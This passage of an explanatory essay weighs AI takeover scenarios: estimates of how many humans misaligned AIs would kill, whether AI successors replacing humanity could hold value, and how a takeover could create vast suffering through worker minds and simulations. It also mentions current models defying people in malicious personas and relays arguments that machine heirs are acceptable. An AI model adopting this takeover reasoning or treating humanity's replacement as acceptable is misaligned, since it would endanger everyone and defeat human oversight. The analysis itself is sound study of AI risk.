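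A more technical objection is that caring slightly about humans needn't mean devoting a small share of resources to them. Suppose an AI scores one point for every galaxy it fills with paperclips and half a point if humanity survives. It prefers a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them. It would accept a month's delay to save them, which would lose it 0.08 points, but not a year's delay, which would lose it 0.93. If human survival were worth only a hundredth of a point, it would refuse even the month. A reader of Greenblatt's notes compared this to someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys peaches every time rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

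Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of care, a willingness to spend perhaps a billionth of one's resources on something however rich one becomes. He added that even people who try to do the most good overall would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not be like this, because it would have no reason to favour the people who were using the matter first. The paperclip maximiser is such an AI, so his optimism depends on the first AIs to take over being more like people than like the maximiser.

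An AI that counted each month of delay as a loss of 1% of everything it could ever have would give up over 500 million times as much by waiting as a patient AI would. But Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also have less to gain from a takeover that took years, and might prefer to make a deal with people.

Competition could have the same effect on a patient AI. If industry doubles every month, an AI that pauses for a month to build shelters ends up with half the industry of a rival that doesn't. Even if the delay would barely affect the AIs as a group, it could make one of them lose the war. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects any such struggle to be short, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead. The rivals could also agree to pause together, but they would need a way to check that nobody was cheating.

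### Putting numbers on it

Greenblatt uses these considerations to estimate what would happen if misaligned AIs took over. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort", and all the inputs are guesses, but he sets them out clearly enough for readers to substitute their own.

He starts with industrial growth. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that something such as impatience or competition would stop a slight reason from being enough. The chance that people are spared is then

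0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

which he rounds to 70%. He thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more strongly, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on people. This would overcome some of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the result to 72%. Some AIs might not want rapid growth at all, and this brings it to about 75%. In the other 25% of takeovers industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, and in 15% it kills everyone.

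He then adds a 5% chance that the takeover itself kills everyone and a 4% chance that goals concerning humans do:

chance of extinction ≈ 15% + 5% + 4% = 24%

He rounds this to 25%. Adding the figures slightly overstates the total, since humans can only go extinct once. If each figure is the chance of extinction given that some humans survived the earlier causes, the total is 1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96), or about 22%. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

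In the remaining 75% of takeovers he expects an average of 35% of people to die from all causes together:

expected share of people killed ≈ (0.25 × 100%) + (0.75 × 35%) ≈ 51%

Half of humanity, or about four billion people, is an average over futures that range from hardly any deaths to no survivors. It doesn't mean he expects about half to die.

The result depends mostly on the 85% chance that AIs would care at least slightly. One reader who accepted the outline of the argument put that chance at only 10–15%. With 15%, the first step gives 0.15 × 0.80 = 12%, so industrial growth would kill a large share of humanity in most takeovers.

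John Clark Levin, who also writes about AI risk, reached a much higher figure in 2026. He expects 89% of people to die on average if AIs take over. He arrives at it from estimates that cover every future with superintelligence, including those without a takeover. He gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or only a tiny number survive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. The 89% follows if only the first two groups count as takeovers and about half the people die in the middle one:

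(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) = 33 ÷ 37 ≈ 89%

On this reading, every AI takeover kills at least 1% of people. If ten of the 63 percentage points represented takeovers with hardly any deaths, the average would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or 70%. Part of the disagreement with Greenblatt is therefore about how likely AIs are to take over while killing hardly anyone.

Levin doubts that AIs would kill billions by accident and leave the rest alive, because people would fight back. If the oceans began to boil, people would attack the AI with every means they had, and it would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. He adds that societies tend to hold out until their defences fail and then collapse quickly, as when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals. Greenblatt, by contrast, assumes that AIs could spare people at little risk to themselves. Christiano similarly argues that even a moderately advanced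 civilisation could protect itself from human attack using less than a trillionth of its resources. Levin's argument is strongest for an AI that starts heating the planet before its position is secure, since one that had already disarmed everyone would have little to fear from them.

Levin also compares a takeover to an airliner crash. Among crashes that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share, because only a narrow range of impacts is severe enough to kill many passengers but mild enough to spare many others. But the passengers on an airliner all suffer the same impact, whereas people live in different countries, climates and types of shelter, so a takeover might kill an intermediate share of them, as the Black Death did in Europe.

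Finally, Greenblatt pictures AIs that mostly weigh tradeoffs sensibly, while Levin expects some to act irrationally. He notes that when today's models defy people, they have often slipped into a confused or malicious persona. The experiments on emergent misalignment partly support this. However, an AI too erratic to notice that sparing people would take few resources might also be too erratic to defeat them, so irrationality could make takeovers less likely as well as more deadly.

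Both estimates are too imprecise to settle much. Greenblatt's has the advantage that readers can see which guess they disagree with. Levin's is a useful reminder that survival might depend more on what happened in the months before the AI was secure than on the resources it would be willing to use on people afterwards.

### Who would count as a survivor

These estimates also depend on what counts as dying. Human extinction means no humans are left alive. Having no human descendants is slightly different, because people can have successors who are not biologically human, and a body can survive when the person in it arguably has not. Descendants in this broader sense come from people alive today through birth, copying or changes they accepted.

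People living in a reserve are the simplest case. If an AI kept a million people on an island and let them have children, humanity would survive and have descendants, though they might have no say in anything outside the island. If the AI fed them well but prevented births, they would die out within about 120 years without anyone being killed. Greenblatt would count the second case as extinction, because he includes any takeover that leads to the death of every human within 300 years, unless people freely chose to die out.

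Uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. A scan that is never run is more a record of a person than a survivor. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, much less than preserving the Earth, so an AI that cared very slightly about humans might choose it. He doesn't count people as dead if they agreed to the upload or would accept it after thinking it over, but he does if they would still object. Consent may be hard to judge, though, because an AI could destroy every other option and then offer people a choice between a bare shelter and a digital life of luxury.

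An AI could also alter everyone's brain without asking, so that they adored it and forgot their old attachments. There would still be eight billion medically healthy humans, but Greenblatt would count them as dead if the changes turned them into extremely different people, or if they would have considered the changes as bad as death. They also wouldn't be descendants through changes that people had accepted. Slow alteration is harder to classify. An AI might persuade each generation to accept one small improvement until, after fifty generations, nothing remained that the first would have recognised. Soares similarly worried that people could approve every step and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen. But people have also changed this way to some extent in ordinary history, and few would say that medieval peasants have no descendants because we don't share their religion or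 way of life.

If an AI recreated humans after an extinction, their connection to us would depend on how it made them. An AI might store a scan of your brain and run it a billion years later for alien customers. The running scan would remember your childhood and would arguably be a continuation of you, although Soares thinks most people would still say you had died. If the AI instead grew babies from stored DNA, they would be human and have human ancestors, but no human would have raised them and they would inherit only the culture that the AI chose to teach. If it designed humanlike beings using only its knowledge of biology, they would resemble us without descending from us. Greenblatt doesn't count later humans who don't really follow from people alive today, so by his definition humanity would still have gone extinct.

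A paperclip maximiser could leave survivors of any of these kinds if somebody gave it paperclips in return. A single frozen scan would make "everyone dies" false on some definitions, but it would hardly comfort anyone. This is partly why Soares considers the question a side issue. He says his main concern is who gets to shape the universe, and in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* he and Yudkowsky call it a waste of a universe to confine humanity to a "terrarium". Most people would probably give more weight than Soares does to whether they and their children live.

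### Other species

An AI that used a plague that killed only humans to take over might leave whales and oak trees unharmed at first, but its industry would then start to use the land and sunlight they need. If the plague came without an AI takeover, it would be reasonable to hope that nature would recover, as forests have grown back around Chernobyl.

Waste heat would kill most other species along with us. Few animals or plants can live for long above 50°C, and twelve doublings of energy use would bring the Earth's average temperature to about 55°C. Some microbes would last longer, since the hardiest known ones can grow at up to about 122°C. These might survive the thirteenth doubling near the poles or deep underground, but are very unlikely to survive the fourteenth. None would survive if the AI took the planet apart for materials.

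Other species would also take more resources to save than people would. A shelter for people needs air, water, food and perhaps a garden, whereas preserving rainforests and coral reefs means leaving most of the planet's surface and climate alone. Greenblatt thinks that even this would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but that an AI with very little interest in people might boil the oceans and keep humans alive in shelters. An AI that had learned to value wild nature for its own sake might instead protect it by removing humans, because they damage it more than any other species does.

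## Whether what replaces humanity could be worth anything

If AIs took over and every human died, the galaxies within reach would probably not stay empty. In one possible future, machines turn those galaxies, and eventually themselves, into paperclips. In another, trillions of artificial minds live there, make friends, argue about mathematics and look forward to things. Humans would be extinct in both futures, but only the second would contain anyone whose life could go well.

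A successor is an AI civilisation that replaces humanity, whether or not it has value in itself. Some people would be content to leave the universe to a successor, while others think almost any successor would waste it. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether AIs would be conscious, and partly about how closely a good future must resemble what humans want now.

### The case for machine heirs

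The roboticist Hans Moravec saw little reason to mind if machines replaced us. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that competition would push both human and machine minds towards whatever form works best, so the human form would not last long whoever won. The economist Robin Hanson regards future AIs as a kind of descendant. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Hanson thinks people who fear AI takeover treat AIs as outsiders and want too much control over the values of later generations, even though future humans would also come to have values very unlike ours.

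Moravec's argument shows at most that minds will change, and some changes are worse than others. Competition favours whatever survives and spreads, and tapeworms do both without having much that we value. History supports Hanson, since a devout European of 1500 would find much of modern life offensive, and few of us conclude that modern life is worthless. But that European shared much with us, including friendship, grief, curiosity and a dislike of tedium. An AI might differ from us in ways that no human generation has differed from its parents.

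### Why value might be fragile

Yudkowsky gave the best-known answer to this optimism in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He says he grew up on science fiction in which the villains enslave aliens for not looking human, and that he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not share. But he thinks such a galaxy would exist only if somebody's goals favoured it. He argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it are inherited in detail from human morality.

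He supports this by imagining minds that have nearly all of our values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends but not care whether it had really done either, so it would live in a permanent illusion. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. In Yudkowsky's view, each of these omissions could make the whole future worthless. He claims that more than one possible omission would do this, not that every one would.

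Whether he is right depends on how the ingredients of a good future combine. Suppose there are only two, happiness and variety, and an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between them. One possible rule is

worth = √(happiness × variety)

An even split scores √(50 × 50) = 50, which is the highest possible score. An AI that doesn't care about variety puts all 100 units into happiness and scores 0. But perhaps the ingredients add up instead:

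worth = √happiness + √variety

Now the even split scores 14.1 and the AI's choice scores 10, so the future keeps 71% of its possible value. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive to the extent that our values follow the first rule. Consciousness seems to follow it, at least for people who think happiness has to be felt by someone. A sense of humour may be closer to the second rule, since a future without jokes would be worse but could still be worth having.

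Boredom is harder to classify. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* lists it with sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would most reduce the value of the future. But some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe that repeated a perfect experience forever, and one reader of Pressman's discussion thought such a universe would at least be better than nothing.

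Several critics reply that any capable AI would get bored. They argue that an AI that kept repeating one experiment would never invent anything, so a capable one would learn to try new things whatever its goal. Pressman adds that language models can get stuck in loops, because each repetition of a word makes another more likely, so a working agent needs some way to break out.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. An AI with a goal would explore only while exploring helped it reach that goal. It might test a million paperclip designs, but once it was confident it had found the best one, it would make that design over and over. A gold-mining robot would soon leave an empty shaft but would keep mining wherever it found gold. So the critics are right that an AI would have something like boredom while it still had problems to solve, but it wouldn't necessarily want variety in what it finally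 made.

A further claim is that even a small error in an AI's values would ruin the future. The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has found is extremal Goodhart, a version of the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Two sets of values can agree about all the familiar cases but disagree about extreme ones, and a superintelligence would seek out the extremes. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. On one stretch of the San Francisco area's railway, all the trains go to the same stations, so it doesn't matter which line you take. After that the lines split, and one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

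Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive. He also cites an objection from the AI researcher Katja Grace, who points out that Yudkowsky's examples are a special kind of small difference because each removes a whole ingredient. An AI that cared only somewhat less about variety than we do might divide the resources 60 to 40, which even under the first rule would score √(60 × 40) ≈ 49 out of a possible 50. Yudkowsky's examples are good evidence that leaving out a value can be disastrous, but much weaker evidence that getting one slightly wrong would be.

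Hanson rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion. In a comment quoted on the LessWrong page *What is human morals and metamorals?*, he asked whether the universe had been "terribly lucky" to produce humanlike values. Someone replied on the same page that any species that evolved intelligence would approve of the values it happened to have. That removes the need for luck, but it also means that calling a future "worthless" is a judgement that depends on the values of whoever makes it. Yudkowsky accepts this. He says that our wish for a future full of strange and wonderful minds is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser would not share.

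### A civilisation with nobody in it

Consciousness may be the most important thing missing from whatever replaces humanity. A creature is conscious, as the word is used here, if there is something it is like to be that creature. A dog that touches a hot stove feels pain, whereas a thermostat detects heat and presumably feels nothing.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society with technology and institutions far more intricate than ours, but in which nobody is conscious. He calls it a "Disneyland without children". It might trade between the stars, prove theorems and build beautiful cities, but no one would benefit from any of it.

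Competition could produce such a society even if its first members were conscious. Suppose digital minds run companies, and each company can replace part of a mind with a specialised program that does the same work at lower cost. One program handles negotiation, another planning, and eventually no complete mind remains. If consciousness uses extra computing power without improving the work, companies that keep it will lose to those that don't. Bostrom presents this only as a possibility. Consciousness might be the most efficient way to do certain kinds of thinking, in which case competition would preserve it.

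Most theories of what makes a life go well would find little or nothing of value in this society. If only pleasure and pain matter, it contains nothing that matters. Many people also value friendship, knowledge and achievement for their own sake, but they usually have in mind a friend who feels affection and a scientist who understands the discovery. Some theories say that what matters is whether creatures get what they want, so a machine's goals might count even if it felt nothing. A few philosophers doubt that consciousness, as people ordinarily conceive of it, exists. Carlsmith knows some who share this kind of doubt and tie moral importance to consciousness much less closely than Yudkowsky does.

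Checking whether a successor was conscious would be difficult. A model that learned from human writing could describe heartbreak convincingly whether or not it felt anything. Developers train models in how to talk about their own consciousness, so a model's denial is poor evidence too.

### Which AIs would make good successors

Consciousness alone doesn't make an AI a good successor. In 2018 Christiano asked which unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that aren't trying to do what people want, we should be happy to see take over the universe. He warned against confusing two properties. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay about his argument written partly with the help of language models, describes them as having morally desirable preferences and being a moral patient, meaning that its welfare matters for its own sake. An AI could have either property without the other.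 A conscious paperclip maximiser might deserve kind treatment, but this would be no reason to let it take over the universe.

Christiano thinks people who are relaxed about successors tend to compare AIs to children. He finds it equally accurate to compare them to companies, though he admits that neither comparison is accurate. We might get an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe and maximises its own kind of profit, rather than artificial children who spread through the universe and make their own kind of art. Developers can train an AI to seem lovable, and he worries that people would then give it power because they felt sorry for it, and that anyone who objected would look heartless.

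His definition of a good successor is demanding. He would have to prefer giving it control to a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI, which does what people want, and a 10% chance of extinction. If the aligned AI's future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

so someone who goes by expected value would accept only a successor worth more than 90. When Christiano guessed how much of the value lost by building an unaligned AI its own flourishing might restore, he said 25%. He added that more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%.

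He thinks some unaligned AIs would qualify, and gives an example that he calls completely insane. People could simulate the Earth, wait for evolution to produce an intelligent species, and hand over the real world when its civilisation was almost as mature as ours. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap planets, and each would avoid the risk of building its own AI. Selfish civilisations could exploit the arrangement by accepting a new planet without giving up their own. The simulators would therefore hand over control only if tests showed that the simulated species would make the same offer to others.

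One reader objected that we would trust such a species only because we expected its values to resemble ours, and that it would then be aligned in every way that matters. The disagreement is partly about the word "aligned". Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, and the simulated species would be pursuing its own ends. But the reader was right that our trust would depend on shared values. The example shows that a good successor need not obey us, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary AI training to produce one.

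Christiano still prefers aligned AI, because people who keep control can think longer and hand over later if they decide they should. A handover to an AI could probably never be reversed.

### Would aligned AIs be any better?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, questioned this preference in 2024. He considered total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, no matter whose it is. Alignment gives AIs human preferences, but a utilitarian has no special attachment to those. Barnett therefore argued that alignment matters on this view only if it leads to more conscious beings or better lives, and he found no strong reason to expect that it would. (He does think it is good for the people alive today.)

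He expects sophisticated AIs to be conscious whether or not they are aligned. Octopuses are probably conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If so, consciousness has arisen at least twice, which suggests that it isn't a rare accident. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a brain processes information rather than what it is made of, and aligned and unaligned AIs would process information in similar ways.

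Even an AI with a silly goal might enjoy achieving it. Barnett compares an AI that wants a paperclip to a person who wants a luxury wristwatch. Neither object has much moral importance, but getting it could satisfy whoever wanted it. He also expects an unaligned AI's goals to be less strange than making paperclips, since it would have learned its concepts from human writing.

Barnett also does not think humans would use the galaxies to create as much welfare as possible. Few people are utilitarians. They mostly spend money on themselves and their families, and when they breed conscious creatures in large numbers, it is usually for food. Most people also want to leave wild places alone, whereas an AI might fill them with computers running happy minds.

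Readers disputed several of these steps. One noted that the octopus shows only that consciousness often comes with animal intelligence. An AI whose power comes mainly from searching through possible plans, as a chess program's does, might become very capable without whatever makes an octopus conscious.

Greenblatt disagreed with Barnett, arguing that conscious workers might be a by-product of making paperclips, but that someone who set out to create good lives could create far more of them with the same resources. Suppose a paperclip civilisation needs one conscious manager for each star, while a civilisation that values people supports a billion people around each. Even if the managers love their work, the first civilisation contains a billionth as many good lives. A paperclip maximiser would also dismantle the managers once it no longer needed them.

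Greenblatt's argument works only if someone in a future controlled by humans wants to create good lives on a large scale. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, offered a simple model of why this is more likely if humans stay in control. In his model, there are a million possible sets of values, and living humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. An aligned AI gives each of the thousand an equal share of resources, so yours gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI ends up with one of the million at random, so your expected share is 1/1,000,000.

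Barnett replied that Shah's reasoning would also count against our grandchildren, whose values we can't predict either. Shah answered that he shares much more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI, so he expects their values to be closer to his. The weakest part of Shah's model is the random draw, since an AI trained on human writing would not pick its values at random. If there were a 50% chance that it ended up with the same thousand as humans, your expected share would be about 1/2,000, half of what an aligned AI would give you. The model therefore supports alignment, but the size of the advantage depends on how much AIs learn from us.

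Barnett makes a good case against assuming that an AI civilisation would be unconscious. His conclusion that alignment may make little difference to a utilitarian is less convincing, because it treats ignorance about AI values as evidence that those values would be about as good as ours. Some humans, at least, want the universe to be full of good lives.

### Putting a number on successors

In 2025, Pressman tried to estimate how likely AI successors are to be worth something. He began with Yudkowsky's description of a good future, "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun", and broke it into properties that AIs might have.

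| Property | Pressman's estimate | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% | Language models already show signs of self-awareness, though planning by search may not require it |
| There are separate minds to care about | 90% | Signals between stars are too slow for a single mind |
| They care about each other | 99%, if they want fun | Fun is often better in company |
| They get bored | 90% | Agents need a way out of loops |
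| They avoid wireheading | 80% | Agents that cheat on their rewards are not much use |
| They keep learning actively | 90% | Successful agents seek out new challenges |

Wireheading means seizing control of one's own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was for, as if a student hacked the school's computer to change a grade. Pressman also gave a 50% chance that successors would feel they had free will, but he left this out because he didn't consider it essential. He multiplied the other six:

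0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 46%

He lowered this to one third, because a good future probably needs things that he hadn't listed.

He then estimated the chance of the classic paperclip outcome, in which nothing of value remains, by multiplying the chances that each property is missing:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0000004

This is 4 in 10 million. Pressman found the figure a little extreme and advised readers not to take it literally, but he thought it was consistent with his earlier view that the chance was below 1%.

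Pressman's second calculation gives the chance that all six properties are missing at once. That isn't the chance he set out to estimate, because a future can be worthless with only one missing. If consciousness is necessary for value, his own 20% chance that successors lack it makes the chance of a worthless future at least 20%, which is 500,000 times the result of his calculation.

| What a future needs to have any value | Chance that it is worthless |
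|---|---|
| At least one of the six properties | 0.00004% |
| Consciousness | 20% |
| Consciousness and boredom | 28% |
| All six properties | 54% |

The figure in the last row is 1 minus Pressman's 46%, and one of his readers made the same correction. That row represents the strictest version of Yudkowsky's view. The first row represents a view that hardly anyone holds, that an unconscious AI would make the future worth something if it kept learning. A paperclip maximiser could easily keep learning, and it could also avoid loops and work with copies of itself, so even the chance of all six failures is not the chance of a paperclip maximiser.

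The same calculation contains a smaller mistake. Pressman's 99% chance that successors care about each other assumes that they want to have fun and that there are others to have it with. Neither is true in the case he is now considering, so the chance that they fail to care about each other is about 100%, not 1%. Correcting this alone raises his result to 4 in 100,000.

Multiplying also assumes that the properties are independent, which they probably aren't. Training that produces a humanlike mind might supply most of them together, while an AI built around search might lack most of them. If the properties occur together as often as Pressman's figures allow, the chance of having all six rises to about 79%, and the chance of lacking all six rises to 10%. If the failures overlap as little as possible, the chance of having all six falls to about 30%. His estimates are compatible with anything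 in that range. Correlation doesn't affect the 20% chance that successors are unconscious, because that is a single estimate.

But that estimate could change over time. A reader pointed out that AIs might be conscious when they took over and later remove their consciousness if they didn't value it, much as in Bostrom's competing companies. Another reader doubted that an intelligent mind could function without consciousness.

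Pressman used his estimate to argue that a good successor makes the risk of building AI more acceptable. He supposed that a 30-year pause in AI development carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that ends industrial civilisation for good, and that continuing carries a 10% chance of a murderous successor whose future is worth 70% as much as ours. If the war leaves a future worth 0 and a good human future is worth 100, then

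pausing = 0.85 × 100 = 85

continuing = 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 70 = 97

Pressman says he would prefer the pause if the successor were a paperclip maximiser. But continuing would then be worth 90, still more than the pause's 85, so his guesses about war and takeover favour continuing even if the successor is worth nothing. He could defend his preference by counting the effects on aliens, since a paperclip maximiser might take galaxies that another civilisation would have used well, whereas a ruined Earth would not.

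### Would other people's values be any better?

Carlsmith accepts much of Yudkowsky's picture for the sake of argument and asks why it should apply only to AIs. If a superintelligence whose values differ slightly from yours would create a worthless future, other people's values might be as dangerous to you as an AI's. Yudkowsky considers a future of endlessly repeated bliss worthless, but some of Carlsmith's friends would choose it. If they still wanted it after careful reflection, they would in effect be paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

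People who agree on nearly everything could have the same problem. Carlsmith imagines two utilitarians who both want to fill the universe with pleasure but have slightly different ideas of the best kind, so one wants "hedonium-1" and the other wants "hedonium-2". If value is fragile enough, each would regard the other's universe as a waste. Your own future self could be a threat too, since a book or a love affair might change what you want, and you could then trust only your present self with the universe.

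Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would make a future far better than paperclips. He argues that anyone who agrees needs to explain what protects us from one another's values and why it wouldn't also protect us from an AI's.

One answer is that humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's values to go wrong because its mind will have conflicting impulses, which it could resolve in many different ways. Carlsmith notes that human minds also fit this description.

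A better answer is that people mostly value the same things but disagree about the proportions. Under the first rule for combining happiness and variety, your best outcome is an even split, which scores √(50 × 50) = 50. If your neighbour took over and spent 80 units on happiness and 20 on variety, you would score the result at √(80 × 20) = 40, or 80% of your best. An AI that gave variety nothing would score 0. Differences between humans can therefore be fairly harmless even if leaving out one thing we value would destroy all the value. This answer doesn't cover everyone, because Carlsmith's bliss-loving friends give variety no weight. By the same reasoning, an AI that learned everything we value from human writing, but in odd proportions, might be no worse than the neighbour.

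Carlsmith suggests worrying less about whose values are exactly right and more about the balance of power. Humans have never had identical values, and we manage to live together partly because none of us can impose our values on everyone else, so we don't have to find out what our neighbours would do with absolute power. One reader of the essay added that more people with different values needn't make anyone worse off. Few of us would be better off if the Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion, even though each would have a larger share of the power.

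Carlsmith points out that sharing power helps only if somebody with good values has some of it, since a universe split between staples and thumbtacks would be little better than one full of paperclips. But people with a secure share could do well without agreeing with everyone else. Forethought describes a possible deal in which present human values govern the space around us, while AIs use distant regions to produce whatever is most valuable. If the AIs were wrong about what is valuable, the loss would be enormous, but the people nearby would still have a future they recognised as good.

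## How a takeover could create vast suffering

A future full of paperclips would have no value, but a future can be worse than that. People often think that some lives are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom thought that being incontinent, living on a feeding tube or never getting out of bed would be worse than dying. The patients were judging these conditions in advance, and they might have coped better than they expected. But several countries allow voluntary euthanasia, and some people choose it.

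A suffering risk, or s-risk, extends this idea to a whole civilisation. It is a risk of "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. Factory farming is perhaps the closest precedent. According to the *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies the subject, people have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, and by 2020 the number was about 70 billion a year. Hardly anyone wanted the animals to suffer, but factory farming was an efficient way to produce the cheap meat people wanted.

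### Three grades of suffering

Sotala and Gloor compare outcomes by scoring a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1, and nobody existing as 0.

In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of people suffer terribly, but the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a million of them lived in hellish conditions, 10^19 would suffer, about 85 million times the number of humans who have ever lived. Adding up everyone's wellbeing would still give a total close to +10^25, because nearly everyone else would be happy.

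In a net suffering outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point. If 4 billion people are mostly happy and 6 billion are mostly unhappy, the net total is 4 billion − 6 billion = −2 billion.

A pan-generational net suffering outcome has a negative score across everyone who will ever live. Suppose that the 10 billion people above live in one century and that the next century has 9 billion happy people and 1 billion unhappy ones. The second century scores +8 billion, which brings the total to +6 billion, so the bad period was temporary. If every later century repeats the first one instead, the total falls by 2 billion each time and never recovers. Lock-in could cause this, since nobody would be able to change the conditions that make people miserable.

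The score is crude because someone who is mildly depressed for most of their life gets the same −1 as someone who endures decades of torture. It also weights happiness and suffering equally, which many people reject.

### Suffering as a by-product

A paperclip maximiser could cause vast suffering without having any interest in hurting anyone. It would need to run mines, design spacecraft and coordinate factories in different star systems, and it might build huge numbers of smaller programs to do this. If some of those programs could feel pain, they would be what Sotala and Gloor call suffering subroutines.

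The minds a maximiser creates might feel pain because pain is useful: it makes an animal pull its foot out of a fire and avoid fires afterwards. Something like pain occurs in a wide variety of animals, which suggests that it may be one of the simplest ways to make an agent avoid damage. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argues that an AI with no preference against suffering would create suffering minds if doing so helped its goal even slightly. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can choose between two designs for a worker. One feels nothing and makes 1,000,000 paperclips a day, while the other is often in agony and makes 1,000,001. The maximiser chooses the second because its utility function depends only on the number of paperclips.

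The workers might not have pleasures to make up for this. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as the urge to escape when afraid, while positive emotions encourage people to play and explore, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have a use for fear but not for play. This is quite speculative, since the theory describes humans and an AI could design minds that work differently.

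The AI might also create minds to study them. Bostrom calls it "mind crime" when an AI mistreats conscious minds inside its own computers. For example, to learn how people would react to a threat, an AI might simulate a thousand people in enough detail that they were conscious, frighten them, and delete them afterwards. It might also simulate the evolution of life on many planets to estimate how often intelligent aliens appear and what they want. If the simulated animals could feel, each run would repeat hundreds of millions of years of hunger, disease and predation.

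The AI would only need to simulate people in this much detail if a simpler model didn't work as well. Weather forecasters don't simulate every molecule of air, and an AI might likewise predict people well enough from a rough model that feels nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that finer simulations could give more accurate forecasts, so many kinds of civilisation would have a reason to run them. A rough model could be enough for some questions, while a finer simulation could give better answers to others.

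### Why a modest goal could be worse

A paperclip maximiser would have a reason to limit the simulations it runs, because it could make the matter in its computers into paperclips instead. It would run a simulation only if it expected to gain more paperclips than it could have made from the computer.

Gloor contrasts the paperclip maximiser with a "paperclip protector", an AI that only wants to keep one paperclip safe. It needs hardly any matter for this, so it could use the rest of the reachable universe for defences, research and simulations of possible attackers. An AI that wants exactly a million paperclips and never stops checking its count is similar, as is one that has seized control of its own reward signal and wants to protect it. Gloor therefore suggests avoiding such goals, though he adds that these AIs may be easier to make deals with because they have little use for most of their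 resources.

An AI with a limited goal could fill galaxies with computers instead of paperclips, unless the goal included a penalty for using resources.

Even the maximiser might do enough computing to cause an s-risk. If it spent only a billionth of its resources on simulations and suffering workers, that would still be the equivalent of about four of the 4.13 billion galaxies within reach at the highest launch speed, or roughly a trillion stars.

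### What the argument needs to be true

This could happen only if computer programs can be conscious. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median answer was a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle. The group put the chance that somebody will eventually create one at 73%, with median estimates of 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took the idea seriously.

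A conscious program would not necessarily suffer. A chess program gives low scores to bad positions, and presumably doesn't suffer when it does so. If suffering requires something specific, such as a certain kind of self-model, an AI could run enormous numbers of programs without any of them suffering. But if very simple processes can suffer, the AI could hardly avoid causing suffering.

Pain would also have to do something that painless designs can't do as efficiently. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", in which things going badly feels slightly less wonderful than things going well. Suppose an ordinary worker feels 0 when it succeeds and −3 when it fails, while a blissful one feels 10 and 7. The difference is 3 for both, so if only the difference guides behaviour, they learn equally well. An AI that cared at all about suffering would build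 the blissful worker, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to prefer either and might copy whichever design it found first.

The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds will be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly towards good. The optimists expected developers to design minds for well-being, and thought that digital minds could modify themselves. The pessimists expected developers to neglect the minds' welfare, and some worried about intense suffering during training. The experts also expected the number of digital minds to grow fast. Their median forecast was that within five years of the first digital mind, all digital minds together could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. These forecasts mostly concern minds built by companies, which might improve the minds' lives if customers complained, whereas an AI that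 had taken over would have no customers.

### Near misses

An AI that cares about people in the wrong way could be worse than one that doesn't care at all. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik calls this a near miss and describes two cases.

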